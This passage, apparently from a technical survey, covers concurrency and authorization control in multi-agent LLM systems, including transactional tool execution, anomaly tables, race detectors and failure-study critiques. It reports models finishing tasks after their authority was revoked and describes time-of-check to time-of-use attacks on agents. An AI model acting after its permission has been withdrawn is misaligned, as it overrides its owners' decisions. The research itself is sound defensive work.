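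Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models respect a revocation when nothing enforces it. The prompt stated the authorization rule, and an owner withdrew permission during the task. When a timely notice arrived, the GPT, Claude Fable and Claude Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorized actions, while Qwen and Gemma avoided fewer. Without a notice, all five mostly completed the task without authority, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the change. These results partly support Lyu and colleagues, since strong models do respond to notifications, but they also show that compliance depends heavily on someone sending a notice.

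In a set of coding tasks, a service that checked only versions carried out all twelve production releases whose approval had been revoked, while a service that also checked authority refused all twelve. After eleven of those refusals, the agents instead published to a test site, which they had separate permission to use and which their instructions named as a fallback.

A spending limit raises the same problem, because every approved purchase uses up some of it. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two requests that each pass a check when a team has spent 9 credits, but together bring its spending to 11, which is over budget. The paper also points out that human review lengthens the gap between check and purchase, since other purchases can go through while a request waits for a person. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) lists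 seven recent systems that move such checks closer to the action.

### Running a tool and settling its effect

So far the action has been a database write, which the system can still cancel at the last moment. An email can't be taken back once it is sent. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. Most agent frameworks treat each effect as final when the tool returns. If the flight then falls through, the agent can cancel the hotel, but the customer already has the email.

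Atomix separates running a tool from *settling* its effect, which means making the effect final. A small wrapper around each tool, called an adapter, records what every call reads and changes. When all the calls have returned, the program that coordinates the agents seals the transaction so that nothing more can join it. Atomix settles the effects only after every earlier transaction on the same resources has finished.

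To decide when that point has come, Atomix gives each transaction *T* a number *e*(*T*) and each resource *r* a counter called its *frontier*. The coordinating program raises the frontier to *e* only when every transaction that touches *r* and has a number below *e* has finished. *T* may settle once

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* read or changed.

If an earlier transaction changes something *T* has read, *T* aborts and retries. Agents working on unrelated resources never wait for each other.

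How a transaction handles an effect depends on whether anyone can reverse it. Some effects can't simply be rolled back but can be offset by a later action, such as cancelling a booking, which is called *compensation*.

| Effect | Example | While the agent works | If the transaction commits | If it aborts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | edit to a file | happens at once | stays | Atomix undoes it |
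| Compensatable | hotel booking | happens at once | stays | Atomix cancels it, perhaps for a fee |
| Deferrable | write to local storage | waits | Atomix applies it | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | email | waits, and the agent gets a "queued" reply | Atomix sends it | Atomix discards it |

Outsiders can see the first two kinds of effect before the transaction settles, so another traveler may find the hotel full because of a booking that Atomix later cancels. Holding an effect back also works only if the agent can continue without its result. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent negotiating for a user, which has to send an offer to learn how the other side responds.

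Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on 30 customer-service tasks, with a 30 percent chance of a fault in each tool call. Atomix finished 17 tasks cleanly. Restoring a saved checkpoint and rerunning did about as well, with 16, while six other methods each finished at most 2.

The difference between Atomix and checkpoints appeared in tests with email. In 500 runs where no email should have gone out, Atomix sent none, the checkpoint method sent 200, and a method that relied on compensation sent 400. Two older methods also sent none, but only after the researchers had written special support for email. Atomix's protection depends on someone labeling each tool correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabeled the email tool, 300 emails went out.

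### Cordon's three phases

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back more than Atomix does. In its example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, but the message may contain something derived from the key.

Cordon treats the whole task as one transaction with three phases. In the *prepare* phase, it writes file changes to a shadow copy that only this task can read, holds messages in an outbox, and records which earlier results each change or message came from. In the *validate* phase, it checks all of this together against the user's current instructions, the agent's permissions and the system's policy. If validation fails, Cordon discards the file changes and messages. Otherwise, in the *commit* phase, it copies the file changes into the real workspace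 and releases the messages.

Cordon was tested on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect, and it stopped all of them before commit. Defenses modeled on existing products stopped 14 and detected five more only afterwards. The researchers designed the workflows around dangers that appear only across several steps, which favors a system that examines several steps. The test also covers only harm within one agent's task, so it doesn't measure interference between agents.

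Teams benefit mainly because nobody else can read or act on a task's changes until the task commits. But Lyu and colleagues' objection to optimistic control applies here too, since an agent can't use a shadow copy of some files to see how a live cluster responds to a repair.

After a crash, Cordon also doesn't resend a message it may already have sent unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it records the case for audit or compensation. *Agentic Transaction* likewise promises rollback or compensation only for "recoverable effects".

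### Eight anomalies at the tool boundary

Like Khan, Trofimov and Novikov start from the anomalies that a guarantee should exclude, but theirs concern effects outside the database.

| | Anomaly | Example | What would exclude it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Duplicated effect | A retry pays an invoice twice | A service that recognizes repeats |
| A2 | Missing effect | An order commits, but its payment never happened | A reliable answer about the outcome |
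| A3 | Orphaned compensation | The system issues a refund without knowing whether the customer paid | The same answer, before any refund |
| A4 | Uncompensated residue | The agent abandons a trip but can't return the ticket | Cancellation that works, or holding the purchase back |
| A5 | Premature effect | An offer letter goes out before an approval that never comes | A quote, trial run or temporary hold |
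| A6 | Contaminated speculation | Invitations name a room that another branch of the work reserved and then released | A record of what depends on what, checked before commit |
| A7 | Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible versions of one file | Something that orders access to the file |
| A8 | Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws | Control over who sees an effect, and when |

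A6 is close to Khan's causal cascade, and A7 is the familiar conflict between two writers. The other six can happen to an agent working alone, so much of what this view covers isn't concurrency. It includes the reordering of one agent's tool calls, which Khan reproduced in LangGraph, only when the reordering leads to a conflict between agents.

Trofimov and Novikov judge that no current system excludes all eight. Atomix addresses six fully or partly, and Cordon addresses four. None addresses A8, because no agent system can reverse a supplier's decision.

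### A payment that may not have happened

Trofimov and Novikov also identify four limits on what any system can guarantee if it can only call a tool and read the reply. The first concerns calls that never return. Suppose an agent in the refund shop asks a payment service to pay a customer 70, and the call times out. Either the service paid and its reply got lost, or the request never arrived. The shop's software receives the same information in both cases, so it can't choose a different response for each.

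| Next step | If the service had paid | If it had not paid |
|---|---|---|
| Pay again | customer receives 140 | correct |
| Record the refund as paid | correct | customer receives nothing |
| Cancel the refund and take the money back | correct | customer loses 70 |
| Cancel the refund and do nothing else | customer keeps 70 from a cancelled refund | correct |

Every choice is wrong in one of the two cases, and the four errors are, in order, A1, A2, A3 and A4. Choosing at random still risks an error. Waiting avoids the error, but the task may never finish. A more capable model would have the same problem because the missing fact isn't in its context.

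Linearizability doesn't help either, because it leaves open whether a call that never returned took effect. More generally, He and Yu prove that if two histories look identical to the system that decides on commits, and an action is valid in only one of them, no protocol can both avoid every error and have some chance of committing the action.

The service can remove the problem by accepting an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the caller attaches to each intended payment. The service pays the first time it receives the label and returns the original result whenever the label arrives again. "Pay again" is then correct in both columns. Letting the caller look up the payment's status also works, provided the service can rule out that the original request is still in transit.

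The other three limits concern effects that nobody can take back:

- If two agents carry out irreversible actions whose order matters, no general method can repair the result. Something has to put the actions in order beforehand.
- Once an outsider has reacted to an effect, withdrawing the effect doesn't withdraw the reaction.
- Software above the tools can't make irreversible effects on several services happen all together or not at all. If an agent must send a payment and a signed contract, a failure after the first leaves it with one and not the other.

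Mohammadi and colleagues report the last of these for Atomix, which retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects had already gone out. Trofimov and Novikov leave formal proofs of the four limits to later work, but the argument about the payment is short enough to check by hand.

### When an attacker picks the moment

Everyone in these examples has acted in good faith. An attacker can deliberately cause an otherwise rare interleaving by waiting until an agent has checked something and then changing it before the agent acts on it. Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* attack.

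Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a benchmark of 66 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, and judged most of them vulnerable to such an attack. They tested three defenses, which were rewriting the user's request, flagging risky pairs of tool calls, and merging each pair into one tool. Automatic flagging found at most a quarter of the vulnerable sequences. Together, the three defenses lowered the share of runs containing a vulnerable sequence from 12 to 8 percent.

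Fusing was more effective at narrowing the gap between check and use, from nearly two seconds to under a tenth of a second, but it didn't close the gap. A fused tool that makes two calls in quick succession is still weaker than a single atomic call such as the conditional debit.

Web pages are a harder case because they change all the time, even without an attacker. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents that operate a browser. While an agent was planning, the page's layout changed, a value such as a price changed, or a login code expired. All ten agents failed on at least one of these changes. Agents that selected a button through the page's code often coped with a changed layout, while those that clicked on screen coordinates could hit an advertisement that had just appeared. Neither design protected against changed values. In one task,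 the user wanted a ticket only if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was planning.

Jiang and colleagues reduced the risk by watching the page and cancelling the action if anything relevant had changed. This shortens the exposed period from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. The agent can't eliminate this period because a browser has no command that freezes a page while an agent thinks. The seller could eliminate it by accepting an order to buy at no more than $600 and checking the price as part of the sale.

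In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers and traced these attacks to the more general fault of checking an authorization once and then trusting it indefinitely. The review includes a flaw, since fixed, that let early versions of Claude Code run a project's code before the user had said whether to trust the project.

### Whether outsiders will cooperate

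He and Yu's guarantee applies only if every program that writes to the protected data takes the same locks, everything the agent reads passes through the trusted software, and every outside issuer grants reservations on request. A critic could reasonably say that nobody will ever meet these conditions outside a single company.

For most outside tools today, the critic is right. Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 tools offered through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard that lets agents find and call tools. The standard has four fields in which publishers can declare whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. These fields cannot fully express any of the eight capabilities in the survey's table. For example, a publisher can declare that repeating a call is safe, but there is no field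 for an idempotency key. About a quarter of the tools had no declarations. One publisher supplied nearly half the tools and filled in all four fields on every one. Without that publisher, the share with no declarations rises to 47 percent.

The survey covers what tools declare, but some tools can do more than that. Mohammadi and colleagues mention payment services that already accept idempotency keys. Their adapters can use these keys without changes to the service, though somebody has to write an adapter for each tool. An adapter can also hold back an email, but it can't determine whether a payment happened if the service provides no way to check.

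Much of what an agent relies on is inside the company. Spending policies, budgets and managers' approvals can be stored in the same database as the orders, where ordinary locks protect them without any outside party's cooperation. In the purchasing example, only the certificate requires that cooperation. When approvals and orders have different owners, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a single-use permit that expires. The order service consumes the permit in the same step as its write.

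If the certifying body won't grant reservations or offer one of the alternatives, He and Yu's system refuses the order. A company that can't accept this could change its purchasing rule, for example to require only that the certificate was valid at some point in the minute before the order. A signed and dated reply from the issuer would be permanent proof of this, because later events can't change what was true at that time. The company might then buy from a supplier that had lost its certificate up to a minute earlier. Reservations don't remove that kind of risk either, since the issuer can revoke the certificate as soon as the order is durable.

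The shop needs to know whether the money moved in the payment that timed out, and rewording a rule doesn't help with that. If its payment service offers neither idempotency keys nor a reliable status check, the shop can change services or have a person check the account before anyone retries the payment.

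## How common unsafe interleavings are, and what detectors find

All four views depend on agents interfering with each other often enough to make prevention worthwhile. Researchers disagree about whether interference is that common, partly because it is hard to recognize in a log.

### From a log to a verdict

A detector needs a record of which agent read and wrote what, and in what order. Khan's recorder, about 200 lines of Python, logs each operation's reads, writes and times, as in the model described earlier. The detector then works out which events had to come before others, draws an arrow for each conflict, and searches for a forbidden pattern such as a race, a cycle or stale generation.

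Readers can check an example from Yang and colleagues by hand. Agent A writes the file main.py, which calls a function named f_A in utils.py. Meanwhile, agent B renames that function to func_A. Suppose B first searches main.py for calls it would have to update. The trace then has four events.

| Event | Agent | Access | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | reads utils.py | the function is called f_A |
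| 2 | B | reads main.py | no calls to f_A |
| 3 | B | writes utils.py | f_A becomes func_A |
| 4 | A | writes main.py | calls f_A |

The program is now broken, because main.py calls a function that no longer exists.

Event 1 comes before event 4 because A did both, and event 2 comes before event 3 because B did both. The agents exchanged no messages and held no locks, so nothing else fixes the order. Events 1 and 3 are therefore a race on utils.py, and events 2 and 4 are a race on main.py.

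The conflict graph has an arrow from A to B because A read utils.py before B changed it, and an arrow from B to A because B read main.py before A changed it. These arrows form a cycle, so the run doesn't match any serial order. If A had finished first, B would have found the call and renamed it too, and if B had finished first, A would have called func_A.

Khan's test also flags the run. A read utils.py at time 0, B committed a different version at time 1, and A committed at time 2.

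If the recorder misses event 2, the graph has only one arrow, and the cycle test wrongly passes the run. Khan's test still flags the run because it needs only A's operation and B's write.

### One run and other possible runs

Suppose B had finished both its steps before A began. A would have read and used the new name, and the program would have worked. The cycle test and Khan's test would correctly find no problem in that run. A race detector would still report the accesses to both files, because nothing forced B to go first. A race detector can therefore use a successful run to identify problems that might occur in other runs.

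Predictive detectors for ordinary programs also rearrange the recorded events to look for an order that would have caused a failure. Such a prediction is reliable only up to the first read that would have returned a different value, because after that the program might have acted differently. An engineer can often check what an ordinary program would have done by rerunning it in the new order. Rerunning is less informative for an agent, which may act differently even when the order stays the same. A trace can therefore show that agents A and B could have collided, but not what A would have written next.

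### Checking from outside the runtime

Khan's recorder runs inside the runtime, so it can record the order of the writes. Elle and Cobra, two database checkers published in 2020, have only the clients' requests and the replies, so they infer the order from the values. If every write stores a different value, the value a read returns identifies the transaction that wrote it, and that transaction must come before the one that read it.

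The order of two writes is harder to infer. Elle's usual workload has clients append items to lists, so a read that returns "30, 50" shows that 30 was added first. Cobra accepts ordinary overwrites. When the order of some writes is unknown, a solver looks for orders that leave the graph without a cycle. If there are none, the run was not serializable.

In the refund run, both agents read the original 100 and both replaced it, so A's read came before B's write and B's read came before A's write. These two orderings form a cycle in the graph, whichever write came last.

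Yang and colleagues suggest checking agent teams the same way, using an external monitor that treats each run as a history. But a database tester can choose a workload in which every write has a distinct value, whereas agents write whatever their work requires. If two agents both set a task's status to "done", a later read of "done" doesn't show which agent's write it returned. A monitor at the tool boundary could solve this by attaching a unique version number to each write, but it would then no longer be external.

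### What the failure studies recorded

Yang and colleagues argue that many failures usually blamed on poor coordination are concurrency failures. They rely mainly on two studies, but neither supports the figures they cite from it.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures in traces from several agent frameworks into fourteen types, a scheme they call MAST. Yang and colleagues cite its category of "inter-agent misalignment", at 36.9 percent of failures, and attribute it to stale reads and inconsistent state. That percentage comes from 210 traces, and it is 32.3 percent across the larger set of 1,642.

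The category includes failures such as restarting a conversation, not asking for clarification and ignoring what another agent said. Cemri and colleagues attribute these failures to a breakdown in "theory of mind", meaning that agents misjudge what other agents know or need. None of the fourteen definitions mentions a stale read or a concurrent write.

Some of these cases could still be concurrency failures. In another example from Yang and colleagues, agent A announces a plan, agent B sends a correction, and agent C starts on the original plan before the correction arrives. Someone reading the transcript might record that C ignored B. But Yang and colleagues attribute the whole category to concurrency without counting such cases, so 36.9 percent is at best an upper bound.

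Yang and colleagues' other main source is *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with their position paper. Each agent in a team of 2 to 100 held part of a data set, and the team had to compute a single answer, such as the largest number in the set. In 37.2 percent of the analyzed runs, an agent submitted an answer before it had heard from enough of the others, and in 29.9 percent, the agents submitted different answers. Yang and colleagues add these figures together and attribute 67.1 percent of failures to concurrency.

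The sum is wrong, but correcting it doesn't weaken their case. Both figures are shares of all 301 analyzed runs, of which 153 succeeded, and 67 runs had both faults. At least one fault therefore occurred in 135 runs, or 45 percent of the total. If all 135 failed, they make up 91 percent of the 148 failures.

These failures don't support Yang and colleagues' case for isolation. The agents worked in synchronized rounds, and the data they started with never changed. In one run, an agent submitted after contacting only 28 of 100 agents, so its information was incomplete, but none of it was out of date. Running the agents one at a time would have made this worse, because the first agent would have had only its own data. Serializability is therefore the wrong standard for these failures. Yang and colleagues do have a point about using concurrency tools as a remedy, since a standard one, a *barrier*,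 which holds every agent back until all have reported, might have prevented many of the failures.

Liu and colleagues themselves blame reasoning. They found that agents often gathered enough information and then failed to combine it correctly.

Liu and colleagues tested three communication methods. Lost updates were possible in only one, a shared file store in which the last write to a file wins. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded in 31.5 percent of runs with shared files, compared with 40.4 percent with broadcasts and 38.9 percent with direct messages. Overwritten files may explain part of that gap, but Liu and colleagues don't report how many there were. For the other two models, broadcasts did worse than shared files.

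Yang and colleagues also cite systems that perform better with coordination. CodeR, a team of coding agents, resolved 22 percent of its tasks with a graph of which steps depend on which, and 10 percent without the graph. But the graph also gives the agents a plan, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from avoiding conflicts.

### No stale generation in 600 traces

Khan tested the claim more directly by running the stale-generation detector on MAST-Data, the public collection of traces behind the MAST study. The detector found no cases in 600 traces. If those traces were a random sample, the true rate would be below 0.61 percent with 95 percent confidence.

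The 600 traces are the 48 percent of the public collection that Khan could convert into reads and writes, so they are not a random sample. The full collection has 1,242 traces from seven frameworks, each with its own log format. Four frameworks account for 585 of the 600. The sample includes only 13 of the 597 traces from AG2, a framework descended from AutoGen, and none from AppWorld.

Khan suspects that the other 52 percent contain no stale generation either, because most come from systems whose agents communicate by message instead of through shared data. That is plausible but unchecked. AutoGen agents also communicate by message, yet Khan found stale generation in most sessions when AutoGen agents had tools for a shared workspace. Whether the AG2 traces contain stale generation depends on which tools those agents had.

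The conversion could also hide conflicts. The logs didn't list the data each call touched, so Khan's software had to infer it from the tool's name and arguments. If two tools reached the same file under different names, the detector might treat it as two files.

Even so, the result is strong evidence against the broad reading of the MAST figures. If stale reads caused a third of failures in these systems, the detector should have found some. It found none because in few of the traces does one agent read something that another later overwrites, which is necessary for a stale read. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes the systems behind MAST as sharing an orchestrator and a workspace. A shared workspace is safe if each agent finishes its task before the next one starts.

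### Teams that do share data

Khan also used GPT-4o to run six small teams modeled on published examples for AutoGen and LangGraph, with 100 sessions per team. Five of the teams used tools that kept no shared data, and the detector found no stale generation in their 500 sessions. In the sixth, a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace, and the detector flagged 90 of 100 sessions.

Khan concedes that the zero follows from the definition, since agents can't hold stale copies of data they don't share. The 90 is more informative because Khan based that team on a published pattern and did not design it to fail. AutoGen had the agents take turns, so they never generated text at the same time. The detector flagged values that an agent had read in an earlier turn and still held when it committed its work.

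Some of these flags look trivial. In one session, after the executor had read a task, the planner changed its opening from "Plan and execute" to "Continue executing" and left the rest the same. A flag shows that a value changed, but not whether the change altered any decision.

A designer can also look for the danger before running anything. LangGraph runs agents in rounds called *supersteps*, and the agents in one superstep work in parallel. Stale generation between two of them is possible only if one reads a value that the other writes in the same superstep. Khan checked sixteen common team layouts for this and found it possible in six:

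- hierarchical teams
- open collaboration
- swarms
- shared blackboards
- competing agents that must reach a consensus
- parallel workers whose results have no merge rule

The other ten were safe because their agents wrote to separate places, added to a common list or worked in sequence.

Khan then ran the layouts with GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.2. With every model, the detector flagged all 20 runs of each susceptible layout and none of the 20 runs of each safe one. Khan forced the agents in the susceptible layouts to run at the same time, so the results confirm the structural check but don't measure how often such agents would overlap in practice.

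When agents collide, the result is often wrong, as Lyu and colleagues showed using tasks designed to conflict. Nobody has measured how often the tasks that companies give to agents collide, and Khan says that the rate in production is not established.

### A to-do list that disappears

Khan also reproduced a defect in deer-flow, an agent application released by ByteDance. Users could see a to-do list while the agents worked, but it vanished when the agents finished. The bug report was still open in June 2026.

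The cause was a default in LangGraph, which deer-flow runs on. LangGraph stores a team's shared state under named keys, and a new value normally replaces the old one. A later step in deer-flow returned an empty value for the to-do list, which erased the list without an error. The fix is a *reducer*, a function that merges the new value with the old one. In Khan's reproduction, two to-do items disappeared without the reducer and survived with it. In deer-flow itself, the fix then conflicted with another component that had declared the same key with a different type.

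Khan calls this a silent lost update, but it is weak evidence about unsafe interleavings. The step that erased the list ran after the steps that had filled it, so the list would also disappear if every step ran one at a time. A race detector would not flag it. The defect shows that a framework can easily discard work when nobody has specified how to merge it. Running agents in parallel makes such losses more likely.

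LangGraph does catch one kind of conflict. It stops the run with an error if two agents write to the same key in one superstep and the key has no reducer. Khan found reports of that error in 34 projects outside LangGraph's own organization. This shows that developers run into concurrent writes, although a run that stops is much safer than one that loses data. The count doesn't measure how many runs were affected, and at least one report was about a false alarm.

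A test of Letta, a system in which agents can share a block of memory, gives clearer evidence of lost work. In each of six rounds, Khan had four agents add a step to the same plan at the same time. Of the 24 additions, 18 disappeared. An average of one addition per round remained, as would happen if all four agents started from the same copy and each write replaced the one before. Letta's documentation warns of the problem and advises giving each agent its own section.

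Khan doesn't count the Letta losses as stale generation, because Letta puts the current memory into an agent's context before every generation step. Khan therefore concludes that neither Letta nor LangGraph lets agents act on outdated shared state. This is hard to reconcile with the lost additions, since none would have disappeared if every agent had written to an up-to-date copy. The conclusion also covers only state that the framework supplies. A value that an agent fetched with a tool call can still go stale, as agent A's list of the cluster did in the canary case.

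### Tool calls that take effect out of order

The other defect is the tool-effect reordering that Khan reproduced in LangGraph. It occurs in ToolNode, the component that runs a model's tool calls. When a model issues several calls in one turn, ToolNode starts them all at once, and each takes effect whenever it finishes.

Khan gave models a task with five steps that had to happen in order: create a database, set up its tables, load the data, build a search index and open the system to users. GPT-4o-mini issued several calls at once in all 30 turns, always in the right order, but in 22 of them the calls took effect in the wrong order, including all 18 turns in which it issued all five calls together. In some turns, the system opened to users before its database existed.

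ToolNode sorts the results into the order of the calls before it returns them, so the transcript looked correct in every turn. Searching transcripts would therefore miss this fault, and a detector needs a log of when each effect happened.

The tools were simulated, and Khan chose how long each one took. When all five took equally long, the order was always right. The figure of 22 in 30 therefore depends on the chosen delays, but the fault isn't specific to them, because real tools rarely take exactly the same time. How often the fault occurs also depends on the model. Llama 3.2 issued several calls at once in 3 of 30 turns, and two of those went wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued one call at a time in all 60 turns, so it never triggered the fault. Developers who switch models could therefore introduce or remove the fault without changing their own code.

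Users have reported similar problems. In the LangChain forum thread *How can I stop a particular tool from being called in parallel*, a developer using GPT-4o mini reports that a chatbot for answering questions from a database sometimes started the table structure lookup and the query at the same time. A developer in *Controlled Tool Calling in LangChain* turned off parallel calls for a set of browser tools, found that this didn't help, and added locks by hand. In *Race Condition with Parallel Tool Calls*, the transcript itself was out of order, with messages from one agent appearing between the replies to another agent's tool calls.

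### Reports from people who run agent teams

The most detailed account of lost work comes from another forum thread, *Are people hitting race conditions in multi-agent LangChain setups?* A developer noticed that part of a feature was missing even though the program still built without errors. The developer compared what each agent said it had finished with what was left in the code, and found that later edits had overwritten earlier ones. In a test with five Claude Code agents working on the same code, the build also passed, even though about 24 percent of the intended changes had disappeared, including all of one agent's login routes.

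This is one informal test by someone developing a product to prevent the problem, so the 24 percent figure deserves little weight. The developer's method of finding the fault, checking each agent's report against the final files, is more useful. It needs no special recorder and catches lost updates that the build misses. It wouldn't catch the broken call in main.py, because both agents' changes survived.

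A participant in the same thread describes a similar fault in search. If one agent updates a document while another is retrieving passages from it, the second agent may receive a mix of old and new passages. Each passage looks valid, so the agent can't notice the mixture. Recording each passage's version would let a checker detect it.

Meiklejohn's two migrations numbered 267 are also a real case, and there are probably many more that nobody has written up. An agent that overwrites another's work usually reports success, so people discover the loss only if they notice that something is missing. The small number of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that they are rare. The measured rates also come from models that are now well behind the best. Stronger models may check more carefully before they write, but they also take on longer tasks in larger teams, which gives them more chances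 to collide.

### Avoiding shared state

A team can avoid many of these failures by sharing less. The simplest way is to have agents take turns, but then they no longer work in parallel.

Agents can work in parallel without overwriting each other's files if each has a separate copy of the project, which programmers call a *worktree*. Geng and Neubig's agents did better with separate copies than in a shared workspace. Conflicts then appear when the agents merge their work. Version control software reports a conflict if two agents changed the same lines. For main.py and utils.py, it reports nothing because each agent changed a different file, even though the merged program is broken.

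Running the tests after every merge would catch that error if a test calls the function, which is why Yang and colleagues recommend such checks. Meiklejohn's agents also had separate copies, and their migrations still collided because each agent picked the next free number in its own copy, where it couldn't see what the other was doing.

Another approach is to give each file or record a single writer. This prevents lost updates, since no other agent can overwrite the owner's work, but it doesn't prevent stale reads. In the four-event trace, only A wrote main.py and only B wrote utils.py, and the run still had a cycle. A designer who wants to rule out such cycles by dividing up the data has to divide the reads too, so that no agent depends on anything another agent may change during its task. Yang and colleagues say that a perfect division is rarely possible, and it is least likely for the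 closely connected work that teams most need to coordinate.

In AutoGen, each agent keeps its own state, and the others learn about it only through messages. No agent can overwrite another's state, but a message can be out of date by the time its recipient acts on it. Khan notes that some AutoGen users have built their own layer in which agents propose a change, validate it and then commit it, which is close to optimistic concurrency control.

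Reducers let agents share a value without losing any contributions. If two agents add items to a list in the same superstep, the list keeps both agents' items. But a reducer that only collects contributions doesn't check whether they are compatible, so in the refund shop it would record both payments.

Reducers also work only on state inside the framework. In the forum thread about race conditions, a reply explaining LangGraph's design says that anyone who changes an outside file or database has to rely on that system's own protection. It suggests accepting an agent's write only if the agent has read the file since the file was last edited. That is a version check, so a team that can't avoid sharing an outside file needs the same kind of concurrency control that databases use.

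## What random model output does to the proofs

The proofs behind locks, commit checks and model checking come from work on conventional programs, which usually do the same thing given the same input. A language model samples its output, so an agent that reads a balance of 100 may refund 70 in one run and 20 in the next. Most safety proofs still hold because they don't assume repeatable output. Random output is more likely to invalidate claims about how often something happens and tests that replay a recorded run.

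### Proofs that cover every output

The conditional debit is the simplest case. Let *b* be the balance of the refund account and *p* the total of all successful debits. At the start, *b* = 100 and *p* = 0. A debit of *x* succeeds only if 0 ≤ *x* ≤ *b*, and it lowers *b* by *x* and raises *p* by *x*. After every call, *b* + *p* = 100 and *b* ≥ 0, so *p* can't exceed 100.

The proof doesn't depend on where *x* came from, but the tool must also enforce the lower limit, because a "refund" of −50 would raise the balance and let later refunds exceed 100.

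Computer scientists call this kind of choice *nondeterministic*. The agent may take any permitted action, and the proof covers all of them without assigning probabilities. The either/or branches in TraceFix's protocols work this way. Khan describes another system, AgentVerify, that places the model inside a finite-state machine as a nondeterministic oracle. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, describes the same technique.

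Designers of ordinary randomized algorithms also avoid making safety depend on chance. *Making History-Independence-Preserving LL/SC Swappable* (2026) presents a shared-memory algorithm that uses random numbers but is linearizable in every execution.

Khan's theorems have the same form. In the formal model, an operation may commit any values, and the theorems cover every history the runtime can reach. No proof assumes that what an agent reads determines what it writes. The locking runtime therefore prevents stale generation even if the language model is random or someone replaces it halfway through a run.

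Such a proof doesn't distinguish good choices from bad ones within the permitted set. An agent that may refund any amount up to the balance can spend all 100 on the first complaint without violating the theorem.

### Where Khan needs repeatable output

Khan still explicitly assumes that each model call is deterministic, and uses the assumption for one inference, that a stale read mattered. The detector flags a run when an agent read one value and another agent then wrote a different one. Concluding that the staleness mattered requires knowing what the first agent would have done with the new value. A deterministic model would produce one output, but a random model could produce a range of outputs, some of which may match what it did with the old value.

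Khan sketches a probabilistic version of the test. It would flag a run only if the new value had more than some chosen probability of changing the agent's output. To estimate that probability, someone would run the prompt again *k* times with the new value. The sketch assumes at least 100 repetitions, an error margin of 10 percentage points and a bound like Hoeffding's inequality, which says that

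P(the estimate is off by ε or more) ≤ 2e^(−2*k*ε²).

With *k* = 100 and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 27 percent, which is a weak guarantee. Lowering it to 5 percent takes 185 repetitions. Khan didn't prove the bound, because Verus has no theory of real-number probability, and left the probabilistic case open.

The sketch also makes a more basic error in assuming that the chance of a changed output is zero when the old and new values are equal. Its reason is that identical inputs always give identical outputs, which isn't true of a model with random output. Suppose an agent approves half of all requests, whatever balance it reads. If someone reruns it with a different balance, its decision changes half the time, although the balance had no influence. A sound test would involve running the agent repeatedly with each value and checking whether the proportion of approvals differs. Khan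 did measure how often new values changed agents' decisions, and the rate varied widely with the agent's role.

A clean result also applies only to the run that produced it. The same prompt may lead to a stale read next time if the model takes longer or reads something else.

### What a serial order promises about random agents

Serializability theory assumes that each write is a function of what the transaction has read. A random model's output also depends on sampling, but the theory still applies if we imagine that each agent receives a private list of random numbers before the run and uses them whenever it samples. For any given lists, each output is a function of the agent's context, so a run with no cycle in its conflict graph matches a serial run in which the agents use the same lists.

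A serializable execution has the same result as some serial run, including every mistake the agents would have made while taking turns. Eswaran and colleagues' induction assumes that each transaction leaves the data consistent when it runs alone, but an agent with random output does so only with some probability. If each of thirty agents has an independent 2 percent chance of corrupting the data when working alone, a serial run of all thirty stays consistent with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 55 percent, and a serializable system can't be expected to do better.

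It may do worse, because the serial order can depend on the random numbers. Serializability guarantees a matching order for each set of lists, but not necessarily the same order for all of them.

Suppose agent A refunds either 10 or 70 from an account holding 100, with equal probability. A small refund takes thirty seconds, but a large one needs a long justification and takes two minutes. An auditor agent reads the balance after one minute. The table shows the balance the auditor sees.

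| Order | A refunds 10 | A refunds 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor always first | 100 | 100 |
| A always first | 90 | 30 |
| Measured by the clock | 90 | 100 |

Every run in the last row is serializable, but the auditor sees only small refunds. Even choosing the order by a coin toss beforehand couldn't produce this pattern, because the auditor would then see 30 as often as 90. An audit that always waited for A would catch every large refund.

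### How a linearizable object can change the odds

In the audit, the account was atomic and only the timing distorted the result. *Linearizable Implementations Do Not Suffice for Randomized Distributed Computation* (Golab, Higham and Woelfel, 2011) shows that an object that takes several internal steps per operation can itself distort the result, even if it is linearizable.

One of the paper's examples is a register that starts at 1. A writer writes 2, tosses a coin to pick 0 or 2, and writes that number. A reader reads the register once. The scheduler decides who takes the next step, and it chooses steps to make the value read as low as possible. If reads and writes are atomic, the lowest average the scheduler can force is 1. A read before both writes returns 1, and a read after both returns 0 or 2 with equal probability, which averages 1.

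Now suppose the register consists of three bits, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and its value is the position of the lowest bit that is set. To write *v*, the writer sets bit *v* and then clears the bits below it. The reader scans upwards to the first set bit, then scans back down in case a lower bit has been set in the meantime. This register is linearizable. The scheduler runs the steps in this order:

1. The reader scans upwards and finds bit 1 set.
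2. The writer writes 2, tosses the coin and writes the result.
3. The reader scans back down.

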